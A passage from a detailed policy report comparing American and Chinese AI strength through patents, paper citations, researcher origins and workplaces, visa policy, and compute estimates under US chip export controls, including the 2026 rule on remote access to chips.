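*The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese bank MUFG, notes that Chinese applicants file fewer than 10 percent of their patent applications internationally, so most of the inventions have to satisfy only China's examiners and have no protection in foreign markets. Subsidies also raise the count. For years Chinese local governments paid people to obtain patents, which made it worthwhile to apply for inventions that would not otherwise have repaid the fees. In 2021 the national patent office told local governments to end these payments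 by 2025. Patents often take years to grant, so the total for 2024 probably still includes many that subsidies encouraged.

American patents received 51.9 percent of all citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese patents received 29.8 percent. Stanford HAI contrasts the American figure with the American share of new patents, 12.1 percent, but this comparison exaggerates the American lead in citations per patent. The citations cover fifteen years of patents, and the American share of grants was still 42.8 percent in 2015. Those older patents have also had more time to collect citations.

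Comparing patents of the same age is fairer. Ten years after publication, 19 percent of American AI patents had no citation from a later patent, compared with 44 percent of Chinese ones. The difference is real, but inventors everywhere favour patents from their own country. American filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones far less, so much of the citation total for American patents probably comes from other Americans.

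### How the counts entered policy

Cady and Etzioni warned that American obstacles to recruiting and keeping foreign students and scholars would probably speed up China's rise.

Paper counts also reached the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised Congress. Its files, which EPIC (2020) published after a freedom of information request, include an outside report with chapters on the number of AI papers and high-impact papers from China and the world. The commission's chairman, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, did not take such numbers as proof that China was winning. Presenting the interim report in November 2019, he said that the "best and most original papers" still came from the West, according to FedScoop's *China's lead on some aspects of AI doesn't mean it's ahead 'overall'*. NSCAI's *The Final Report* (2021) has a chapter each on talent and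 intellectual property, and describes China's patent policies as a tool of its national strategy. The files do not show how much the paper counts influenced the commission's advice.

In September 2021 the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2021), a website that collects predictions, asked how the ratio of Chinese to American papers in the top 1 percent would change over three years. It used the question as an indicator of the future relationship between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley. The site's administrators cancelled the question because the dataset ended.

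The boldest conclusions came from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank that launched its Critical Technology Tracker in March 2023. ASPI counted how many of the most-cited papers of the previous five years came from each country in 44 fields, including AI, defence, space and energy. The Japan Times (2023) reported that China had a "sometimes stunning lead" and often produced more than five times as many highly cited papers as its closest competitor. ASPI concluded that China had built the foundations to become the world's leading science and technology superpower.

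The word "foundations" is important in that conclusion. Highly cited papers show that a country has many researchers doing work that others use, which a government may well want to know when it plans university funding or student visas. They don't show whether the country's companies can turn the research into an engine, a satellite or an AI model. *China 'Closing Gap' With West In AI* (2024), from ITIF, a Washington think tank, considered papers alongside other evidence, including talent and infrastructure. It counted more than 234,000 Chinese AI papers from 2017 to 2022 against 172,000 American ones, but noted that researchers cited the American papers more often.

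### Why papers no longer track the best models

By the spring of 2023, when ASPI had just published its tracker, China had led in highly cited AI papers for several years by some counts, but that had not produced a lead in models. In May 2023, according to The Next Web, the best American models were still between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese ones on performance tests.

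Part of the reason is what the papers were about. When CSET sorted the highly cited papers of the 2010s by topic, China's were concentrated in computer vision and in uses of AI for surveillance and industry, while American ones were concentrated in new deep learning methods, including the transformer, the design that ChatGPT and its rivals use. The two countries were level in 2019 by number of papers, but the American papers included more of the work that mattered for language models. In a citation count, a paper on face recognition and an equally cited paper on transformers count the same, and in 2019 few people could have said which would matter more.

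Since then the leading companies have become more secretive. Stanford HAI uses a list of notable AI models that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. Industry produced 87 of the 95 models listed for 2025, and universities on their own produced one. Yet companies accounted for only six of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, down from 19 in 2022. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of their most demanding models. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models.

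Some papers attract many citations while revealing little. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 was among the most-cited publications of 2023, although OpenAI did not give the model's size or describe its training data. People cited the report because they used or studied the model, so the count reflected the product's fame more than the value of the report's contents.

Counting models directly avoids this problem and puts a different country, the United States, in the lead. Stanford HAI credited the United States with 50 notable models in 2025 and China with 30, while the online version of the chapter, *Research and Development* (2026), gives 59 and 35. But Epoch AI lists models for advances in performance, historical importance or high citation rates, so citations still influence the result somewhat.

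Corporate secrecy lowers the American paper count more than the Chinese one, because companies produce a larger share of AI papers in the United States than in China (24.6 percent against 18 percent in 2024). Chinese developers also have commercial reasons to publish. According to Brookings, an American think tank, many of them release open-weight models with detailed technical reports to win users at home and abroad. If one of these companies stopped disclosing its methods, as its American competitors have done, China's publication count would fall even if its models were improving.

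## Where AI researchers train and work

Paper counts leave out where the authors came from. In 2020 the think tank MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker reported where leading AI researchers had studied and where they worked. People have since cited it as evidence that China is winning the contest for talent and also as evidence that the United States is.

### How the tracker works

The sample comes from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that accepted about a fifth of the papers submitted to it in 2019. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes the procedure. MacroPolo drew 175 papers at random from the 1,428 accepted. Its staff searched LinkedIn and personal websites to find where each of the 675 authors had taken a first degree, gone to graduate school and found work. They treated the country of the first degree as the author's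 country of origin, then calculated each country's share of the origins and of the workplaces.

MacroPolo describes researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS as roughly the top 20 percent of AI researchers, based on the conference's acceptance rate. But that rate is the share of submitted papers that were accepted, and many AI researchers submit nothing to NeurIPS in a given year. MacroPolo also counts every coauthor of an accepted paper equally, whatever their contribution.

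The country labels are approximate too. The computer scientist Kaiming He studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took a doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. There he and his colleagues wrote the paper on residual networks, a design that nearly all generative AI models now use. Today he is a professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind. Damien Ma of Carnegie China, a branch of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described He's career in a Washington Post article, which 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) summarised for Chinese readers. Under the tracker's rule, He is Chinese by origin. While he was at Microsoft, his workplace was American by headquarters but Chinese by location. MacroPolo used headquarters to compare national workforces, but location to report where Chinese graduates had ended up.

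### Two headlines from one table

In the 2019 sample, 29 percent of the authors had a first degree from China and 20 percent had one from the United States. Yet 59 percent worked for American institutions and only 11 percent for Chinese ones, because most of those with Chinese degrees had left the country. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) found that 56 percent of them were in the United States and 34 percent in China. Of those who had finished graduate school in the United States, 88 percent had stayed there.

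MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the analysis with authors from NeurIPS 2022. The share of leading researchers trained in China had risen to 47 percent, while about 18 percent had trained in the United States. The United States still employed the most, with 42 percent against China's 28 percent.

The two findings led to different headlines. In March 2024, The New York Times reported the shares of researchers' first degrees under the headline *In One Key A.I. Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.* MacroPolo's parent, the Paulson Institute, announced the same results with a headline that called the United States a magnet for the world's best AI talent. Four years earlier, a Times article based on the 2019 data had called Chinese talent an American secret weapon.

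The workplace shares show which countries researchers work in now. The origin shares matter more for the future, but only when combined with the proportion of graduates who stay in their home country. A Tsinghua graduate at Google contributes to American research for as long as they stay there.

### The counts from 2025

MacroPolo closed in 2025, and two groups have since applied its method to NeurIPS 2025 authors. The Economist traced almost 4,000 authors from 600 randomly chosen papers. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Ma and Binyi Yang, published by the Carnegie Endowment in September 2026, covers more than 10,000 of the conference's 25,677 authors, whose data they processed with AI tools. Both counts put China ahead by workplace as well as by origin.

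| Conference and source | Origin: China | Origin: US | Workplace: China | Workplace: US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, MacroPolo | 29% | 20% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022, MacroPolo | 47% | 18% | 28% | 42% |
| 2025, The Economist | 51% | 12% | 37% | 32% |
| 2025, Carnegie Endowment | 57% | 13% | 41% | 34% |

In The Economist's sample, China leads by only five points when researchers are counted by where they work. Co-authors usually work in the same country, so 4,000 authors of 600 papers provide less information than 4,000 people chosen separately. Treating each paper as one observation gives a margin of error of about seven points on the lead. The Carnegie sample is much larger and shows a lead of seven points, so China is probably ahead on this measure.

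Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the study's data came from OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses for submissions, where researchers enter their own career histories. Ma and Yang traced the people whose histories were complete. If researchers in one country fill in their profiles more carefully, that country's measured share rises, even in a large sample.

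The size of the change also depends on the starting point. Carnegie gives the 2022 workplace shares as 46 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China, while MacroPolo gave them as 42 and 28 percent. The American share fell by twelve percentage points in three years when measured from Carnegie's figure, but by eight when measured from MacroPolo's.

These shares do not mean that the United States has fewer researchers than before, because NeurIPS accepted four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. Scaling the samples up to the whole conference gives about 3,200 authors at American institutions in 2019 and 8,700 in 2025. The number at Chinese institutions rose from about 600 to 10,500. The 2019 estimates count people with two papers twice, so the true growth was somewhat larger in both countries.

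The Economist wrote that if the trend continues, leading researchers based in China could outnumber those in America by two to one by 2028. Cady and Etzioni used the same method for papers, and in both cases extending a trend can give implausible results. The American share of leading researchers fell by ten points between 2022 and 2025, and if it kept falling at that pace, it would reach zero in about 2035.

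### What a conference sample leaves out

These samples include only researchers who publish, so company secrecy distorts them as it does paper counts. The Economist adds that Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion. In 2022 Google ranked first among the institutions where the sampled researchers worked. By 2025 the top three were Peking University, Tsinghua University and KAIST in South Korea. It is unclear from the ranking whether Google lost ground in talent or its staff published less.

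There is little other evidence about closed laboratories. The Economist checked 483 people whom OpenAI had credited for GPT-5 and found that 15 percent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. About 35 percent of the NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree. But OpenAI's list included marketing and design staff, so the difference does not prove that Chinese researchers are scarcer in closed laboratories. By contrast, half of the people on a leaked list of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory were described as coming from China.

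The samples also depend on Chinese scientists continuing to attend an international conference. *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* describes a political controversy around NeurIPS, where thousands of Chinese scientists take part each year. If they boycotted it, China's share in the next count would fall even if none of them changed jobs.

Broader counts don't depend on one conference, but they define AI researchers very differently. The data company Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. Stanford HAI, using data from another company, Zeki, counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, almost sixteen times Digital Science's figure. Zeki's broader definition includes people who have contributed models or data collections. Its data exclude China, so Stanford HAI's claim that the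 United States has more AI talent than any other country leaves out the country's main rival. Rogelberg quoted the claim without mentioning this omission.

### Who stayed and who went home

Following the same researchers over time shows whether the United States keeps those it has attracted, which a sample from one year cannot show. Sheehan and Zhuang returned to the 2019 tracker, in which 100 people with Chinese first degrees were at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

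The count gives every departure the same weight, but Sheehan and Zhuang note that the returnees tended to be influential. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the ten who left was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to China and founded Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models.

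*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) uses the OpenAlex catalogue to trace the careers of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had studied and worked only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had studied or worked in the United States, 31 of them for just one year. Zegart and Johnston concluded that American universities were training people who then took their skills home.

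The sample can't fully support that conclusion, because everyone in it had chosen to work on a Chinese company's models. A Chinese student who went to Stanford and stayed at Google would be very unlikely to appear in it, so a high rate of return was almost guaranteed. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in America and could observe both those who stayed and those who left.

The finding about domestic careers does not have this problem. It shows that a Chinese company could build a leading model with a team in which more than half the members had never studied or worked abroad. The true proportion is probably higher, because the study's catalogue seems to have merged people who share a name. It lists DeepSeek authors with current posts at American hospitals, and it records Wenfeng Liang, the company's founder, as having moved back and forth between China and the United States, although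 he built his career in China. The Economist found that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model held a foreign degree.

In June 2026, the Hoover Institution (2026) extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had worked and studied only in China, compared with 55.2 percent a year earlier.

The two kinds of evidence are consistent if the change is happening mainly among younger people. Established researchers have mostly stayed in America, but fewer Chinese graduates now go there. The proportion of Chinese-trained NeurIPS authors who work in China was about a third in 2019, 57 or 58 percent in 2022 and 68 or 69 percent in 2025, depending on who counted. More of those who go abroad now come back. In The Economist's figures, 12 percent of Chinese authors with a foreign graduate degree had returned by 2019 and 28 percent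 by 2025.

### An inflow that fell by 89 percent

The most alarming American figure comes from the 2026 AI Index. Stanford HAI announced that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had dropped 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year. The Next Web misread the second figure to mean that 80 percent of the decline since 2017 had happened in the last year. For every 100 who moved in 2017, about 55 moved in 2024 and 11 in 2025, so the last year accounts for about half of the decline.

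The Stanford HAI chart behind the headline also shows net flow, meaning arrivals in the United States minus departures. The headline describes a fall in arrivals, but the data could equally reflect a rise in departures. If 1,000 people arrive and 700 leave one year, the net flow is 300. If 1,000 arrive the next year and 967 leave, the net flow is 33, an 89 percent drop with no change in arrivals.

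The net flow rose before it fell. An 89 percent drop from 2017 to 26.0 in 2025 implies a net flow of about 236 in 2017, so it grew by more than a third to reach its peak of 324.6 in 2022. These figures appear to be monthly averages, which would make the net gain about 3,900 people in 2022 and 312 in 2025.

Even 312 is a gain, and the United States has over 220,000 researchers, so its inflow can collapse while its total remains huge. Suppose country A has 200,000 researchers and gains 8,000 a year, while country B has 50,000 and gains 5,000. If A's yearly gain drops by 89 percent, to 880, then after ten years A has 208,800 researchers and B has 100,000. B has gone from a quarter of A's total to almost half. At these rates B would catch up after about 36 years, whereas at the original rates it never would.

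Carnegie's study also reports that the United States "saw a net gain" of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and that China had a net loss of 1,729. The American figure is roughly the number of sampled authors who worked in the United States minus the number who took their first degrees there, so it adds up moves made over whole careers. Readers can easily mistake both figures for moves made in 2025 alone.

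### Visas, fees and travel

Counts of AI researchers entered the American visa debate as soon as they were published. In May 2020 President Trump barred certain Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the country, and members of Congress proposed to ban visas for all Chinese graduate students in science and engineering. Trump justified his order as a way to protect American technology from China's military and did not rely on counts of researchers. Days later MacroPolo published its tracker and used it to argue against further restrictions. It calculated that if every Chinese-trained researcher had to go home, the United States would lose 29 percent of its leading AI researchers and two-thirds of its lead over China.

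Under that scenario, the United States would have about 42 percent of the 2019 workplace shares and China about 28. MacroPolo found those same shares in 2022, without any mass expulsion. China had reached that position mostly by keeping more of its own graduates, which American visa policy can only partly influence. In his November 2026 article, Ma used the newer figures to urge the repeal of the 2020 order, arguing that American progress depends heavily on Chinese talent.

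A Stanford HAI brief cited the study of DeepSeek's authors in urging the U.S. government to compete harder for foreign researchers and invest in science education at home.

The H-1B is the main visa through which American employers hire skilled foreigners. In September 2025 Trump set a payment of $100,000 for new applications, and a year later, according to Stan, his administration proposed a fee of $103,265. In the 2025 proclamation, Trump cited the rough doubling of foreign workers in science and technology between 2000 and 2019 as evidence of harm, and accused employers of using the visa to replace Americans with cheaper staff. MacroPolo had treated the same reliance on foreigners as the foundation of America's lead in AI.

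China, by contrast, created a visa for young foreign scientists and engineers, the K visa, which took effect in October 2025. The government presented it as a way to attract talent and encourage exchange, not as a response to a count of AI researchers. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) then used such a count to judge the visa's results, citing Carnegie's ratio of 30 Chinese-trained researchers in the United States for every American-trained one in China. The ratio had been 46 to 1 in 2022.

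The ratio is a poor test of the visa. It covers only people who took their first degrees in America or China, so a scientist in Shanghai with a first degree from India or Germany does not affect it. It also counts only authors whose papers NeurIPS accepted before the visa existed. China may still have difficulty recruiting abroad, and the visa does not address all the causes. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, argues in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that higher pay and access to much more compute draw researchers to the United States.

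Chinese officials have also tried to stop people from leaving. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that they had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential work or be detained by American authorities. These concerns were about security, not talent figures. Companies meanwhile reward people for staying, and Stan reports that Chinese AI and chip firms are giving their engineers shares. Restrictions and rewards can both raise the proportion of researchers who remain in China, and either would look like success in keeping talent in a count of where researchers work.

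## Computing power, from the export controls of 2022 to the rental rule of 2026

The US government has little say in how many researchers China trains, but it can forbid companies to sell China chips. It began doing this on a large scale in October 2022, and American officials have since relied on compute more than on any other measure of the AI race. By this measure the United States also looks far ahead. Pilz and Khan estimated in December 2026 that data centres in the United States held about 11 times as much AI compute as those in China. They also gave ratios of 10, 8.1 and 6.2, because the ratio depends on whose chips are counted and which property of the chips is added up.

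### Why Washington chose chips

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals in key technologies was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China.

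A government that sets a goal for the size of its lead in AI needs a unit to measure that lead. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why compute suits this purpose better than data or algorithms. Large data centres are hard to hide, and regulators can count chips and look up their speed. Sellers can refuse chips to particular buyers, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Only a handful of companies can make the best chips, so a few governments can together control the supply.

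*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the controls are really about AI and that analysts misread them as chip industry policy. Training the model behind ChatGPT in 2023 took about 25,000 chips, and the paper cites experts who think the figure could reach millions by 2030. If they are right, a country without access to that many chips will be unable to compete to build the best models, however many researchers it has.

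Officials also favoured compute because they could regulate it. The Commerce Department can write a rule about chips that takes effect within weeks, but no rule will reduce the number of citations Chinese papers receive. Officials would have had reason to favour compute even if it had been a slightly worse guide to who was ahead.

### The thresholds and the chips that Nvidia built to fit them

In October 2022 BIS set two thresholds to separate AI chips from the ordinary processors in phones and games consoles. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both.

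BIS set the threshold for processing power at 4,800 on a measure now called total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the trillions of operations it carries out per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, then its newest AI chip, carries out about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

BIS set the other threshold at an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Interconnect speed is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, and BIS did not count traffic between a chip and its own memory. Developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips, which must share their results constantly, so slow links leave the processors idle.

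Nvidia then made the H800 for Chinese customers, with the processing power of the H100 but an interconnect speed cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Because that speed fell below one of the two thresholds, Nvidia could sell the H800 without a licence.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect threshold, so a chip with a TPP of 4,800 needed a licence regardless of its interconnect. It also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without that limit, buyers could have assembled the same computing power from many smaller chips. Sellers of chips somewhat below the new limits had to notify the government before shipping them to China. For chips like Nvidia's, this requirement began at a TPP of 2,400 or a density of 3.2.

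Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368. Dividing that by the chip's area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9. Both figures were below the thresholds, the TPP by little more than one percent.

| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (gigabytes per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | When Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 | Never after October 2022 |
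| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Until April 2025 |

The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's processing power, but it reads from memory faster. This speed, called memory bandwidth, matters most when people use a finished model, because the chip has to read through the model's parameters to produce each word of an answer. If the parameters take up 80 gigabytes, the H20 can read them 50 times per second and the H100 about 42 times, so the H20 can write faster for a single user. The H20 is much worse for training, which depends more on processing power.

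Nvidia did nothing illegal. If a rule limits two properties of a chip, the chip's maker has a strong incentive to cut those two and improve the rest. BIS extended its controls to memory in stages. In December 2024 it restricted sales of standalone high-bandwidth memory, and in April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, though the Trump administration later cleared the way for sales of the H20 and the more powerful H200.

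The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025, used TPP to set quotas for whole countries. Most countries would have received 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. Industry and allied governments protested, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

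### Eleven to one, or six to one

Researchers add up chips of different speeds by converting them into equivalents of one type. A B300 equivalent is the processing throughput of one Nvidia B300 chip, so a chip with a quarter of that throughput counts as a quarter of a unit. Pilz and Khan's four ratios differ in which chips they include and, in one case, in what they measure about each chip.

| What Pilz and Khan compare | US compute for each unit of Chinese compute |
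|---|---|
| Data centres located in each country | 11 |
| Compute by the home country of its user | 8.1 |
| The top five developers | 10 (80 percent interval: 6 to 18) |
| The top five developers, by memory bandwidth | 6.2 |

The ratio of 11 is based on where chips are located. Counting by user instead adds the chips that Alibaba or ByteDance rents in Malaysia to China's total. If China has 1 unit of computing power at home and the United States has 11, Chinese companies need to use only 0.36 of a unit abroad to bring the ratio down to 8.1. The full calculation also subtracts the chips that foreigners rent in America from the American total and adds those that American companies use overseas.

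National totals are of little help in judging any one AI model, because a single company usually trains it. This is a reason to compare leading developers. If the ratio of American to Chinese compute is 10 for each country's top five developers but 8.1 nationally by user, the top five American developers must hold a share of their country's compute about a quarter larger than the top five Chinese developers' share of China's.

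The interval for the top five developers is wide. Pilz and Khan think there is an 80 percent chance that the true ratio lies between 6 and 18. The figures 8.1 and 11 measure different things, but both fall well within that interval. The same evidence is compatible with a gap between developers of seven or fifteen times, as well as "ten times".

The ratio falls to 6.2 when Pilz and Khan add up memory bandwidth instead of processing power, partly because of the H20. A thousand H20s equal about 150 H100s in processing power but almost 1,200 in memory bandwidth. Chinese developers bought many such chips because the rules allowed it. Measured by memory bandwidth, the American lead in serving finished models to users is therefore smaller than the processing figures suggest.

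Other recent estimates fall in the same range. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), from the research organisation Forethought, put the American advantage at 9 to 1 in October. In November Dan Wang put it at "roughly seven times" in Freedom Frequency. These estimates are not fully independent, because researchers tend to start from the same few estimates of chip sales, so their agreement is less reassuring.

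These ratios all compare the total computing power each country has, and the gap can look far more lopsided when measured by how much each adds in a year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if it banned all exports of AI chips to China that year and nobody smuggled any. If it approved sales of the B30A, a reduced version of the B300, the ratio would fall below 4. IFP calculated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20 percent more than a B300 cluster of the same power, a difference that Chinese subsidies could easily cover.

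Suppose that the United States starts with 11 units of computing power and China with 1, and that the United States adds another 11 during one year of either policy. If China adds one thirty-first as much, the ratio rises from 11 to about 16. If China adds a quarter as much, it falls to about 6. The size of the lead at the end of 2027 may therefore depend more on decisions about sales than on the computing power Pilz and Khan could count in December 2026.

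### Counts of servers and buildings

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, put China's share of the world's "intelligent computing" at 39 percent and the United States' at 31 percent, which would put China ahead by about a quarter. The ratio between the two countries in CAICT's count differs from Pilz and Khan's ratio by location by a factor of about fourteen.

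Chinese statistics divide computing capacity into general-purpose, intelligent and supercomputing. Intelligent computing means servers with AI chips of any kind. CAICT estimates capacity from server shipments and rated performance, so a modest chip that reads number plates in a car park adds to the total along with the chips that train language models. Shipment data may also miss servers that companies such as Google build for themselves with their own chips. Rated performance does not measure whether the servers are being used.

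A broad count of this kind is reasonable for a ministry that wants to know how much capacity factories, hospitals and city governments have. It is a poor guide to who can train a frontier model, because training one takes very large numbers of fast chips connected to each other, and scattered servers cannot do the same work. IFP and several other American organisations that publish compute ratios also argue for strict chip controls, and a large American lead that is in danger of shrinking helps their case.

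Stanford counts 5,427 American data centres, more than ten times as many as in any other country. This is close to the ratio of 11 only by coincidence, because the number of data centres has no fixed relation to the number of chips inside them. The count itself is also uncertain. *China's AI Data Center Boom* (2026), a Newsweek article, used the commercial database Data Center Map, which listed just over 3,000 American data centres and more than 1,400 others in development. Together, these are still about a thousand fewer than Stanford's count.

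A count of data centres treats every site as equal, however much computing power it has, and this weakness is clearest at the largest sites. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has its flagship AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and Huawei's documents to estimate that the campus could supply up to 286 megawatts to AI equipment, which makes it one of China's largest. Its compute was only about 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

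Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. People often cite electricity as China's advantage in AI, and China does have plenty of power for data centres. But Huawei's chips do less work per megawatt than Nvidia's, so comparing the two sites by megawatts would make Huawei's look stronger than it is.

A Carnegie Endowment (2026) report found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced clusters, which are large groups of linked AI chips, were in the United States in May 2025. A count of clusters reflects what a frontier developer needs more closely than a count of buildings does. But it includes only the clusters that owners announce or outsiders find, and Chinese companies that use restricted chips have good reason not to disclose theirs.

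### Smuggled chips, rented chips and Huawei's output

An error in China's total changes the ratio more than an equal error in the American total, because China's total is smaller. Suppose the United States has 1,100 units of compute and China has 100. An error of 40 units in the American total could put the ratio anywhere from 10.6 to 11.4. The same error in the Chinese total could put it anywhere from 7.9 to 18.3, a range nearly as wide as Pilz and Khan's interval. Three parts of the Chinese total are especially hard to estimate.

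CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That is small compared with total sales of American-designed AI chips between 2022 and 2025, which King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, put at about 20 million H100 equivalents. But the million or so H20s that analysts expected Nvidia to sell China in 2024 had the processing power of only about 150,000 H100s. If the smuggled chips were mostly H100s, they added about as much processing power that year as the legal trade in H20s did.

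Rentals may be larger still. Alibaba and ByteDance were already training models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres in 2025, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). To estimate how much computing power Chinese companies could rent, King started with the 20 million H100 equivalents. She subtracted the chips that had gone to China or to companies that offer no cloud services, which left about 16 million. She then subtracted those that the leading American AI developers had reserved for themselves, which left about 9 million for anyone to rent.

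King concluded that rented American cloud capacity could add more than 60 percent to China's compute. Adding that capacity to the Chinese side, with nothing else changed, would lower a ratio of 11 to less than 7. Pilz and Khan's ratio by user implies a smaller addition, about a third. Cloud companies know the figure for their own customers but do not publish it.

The third unknown is how many chips China makes. In a text published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith cites an IFP estimate that American companies would produce 6.89 million B300 equivalents in 2026, 43 to 111 times Huawei's 62,000 to 160,000. Feith adds that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best Chinese ones. Huawei's total also depends on its supply of high-bandwidth memory, which it needs to finish chips whose processors it has already made, so a count of processors would overstate the number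 of working chips.

The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, calls it virtually impossible for Huawei to close the gap. It argues that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with IFP's figures, under which a hundredfold increase would give Huawei between 6.2 and 16 million B300 equivalents. IFP put total American output for 2026 at 6.89 million. The Council's claim holds if Huawei is at the bottom of IFP's range and Nvidia almost doubles its output in a year, or if the Council started from an earlier and much lower figure for Huawei. The gap is enormous in either case, but the hundredfold comparison may not be literally true.

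### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy because American law treated a chip as a product and its use as a service. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and confirmed that view in 2014. In 2014, nobody was renting thousands of chips to train frontier models.

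Congress and the Commerce Department separately took up remote access to chips. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill described in a Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysis, would redefine exports to include remote access to compute. Cloud companies would have to check that their customers were unrestricted or had a licence, and would face civil and criminal penalties if they didn't. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an American agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas.

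The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its own rule in mid-November, and it took effect on 19 November 2026. The agency disclosed in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.

The rule covers sales of advanced chips anywhere in the world. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Compute counts as significant above a total of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

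The limit is low compared with what a frontier developer needs. The 25,000 chips that CSIS gives for the 2023 model were A100s, an older Nvidia type with a TPP of about 5,000 each, so their combined TPP was about ten times the limit. A data centre under the limit would need roughly ten times as long to repeat that training, and developers now use far more compute.

BIS anticipated some ways around the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot split a Chinese customer's chips among several linked sites. The rule also covers chips that a data centre bought for other customers and later turns over to Chinese ones. Data centres that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face export restrictions. BIS will consider each application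 separately, so the rule is not a ban.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick videos or products for each user, because the bureau does not see the same security threat in them. The exemption may be hard to enforce because a chip that ranks videos during the day can train a language model at night, and only someone who sees what the customer is running can tell the difference.

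BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that the chips will be diverted to other countries. American companies are exempt if they report their shipments. The rule formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule and narrows the ways foreign factories can show that a chip they make for a Chinese designer needs no licence.

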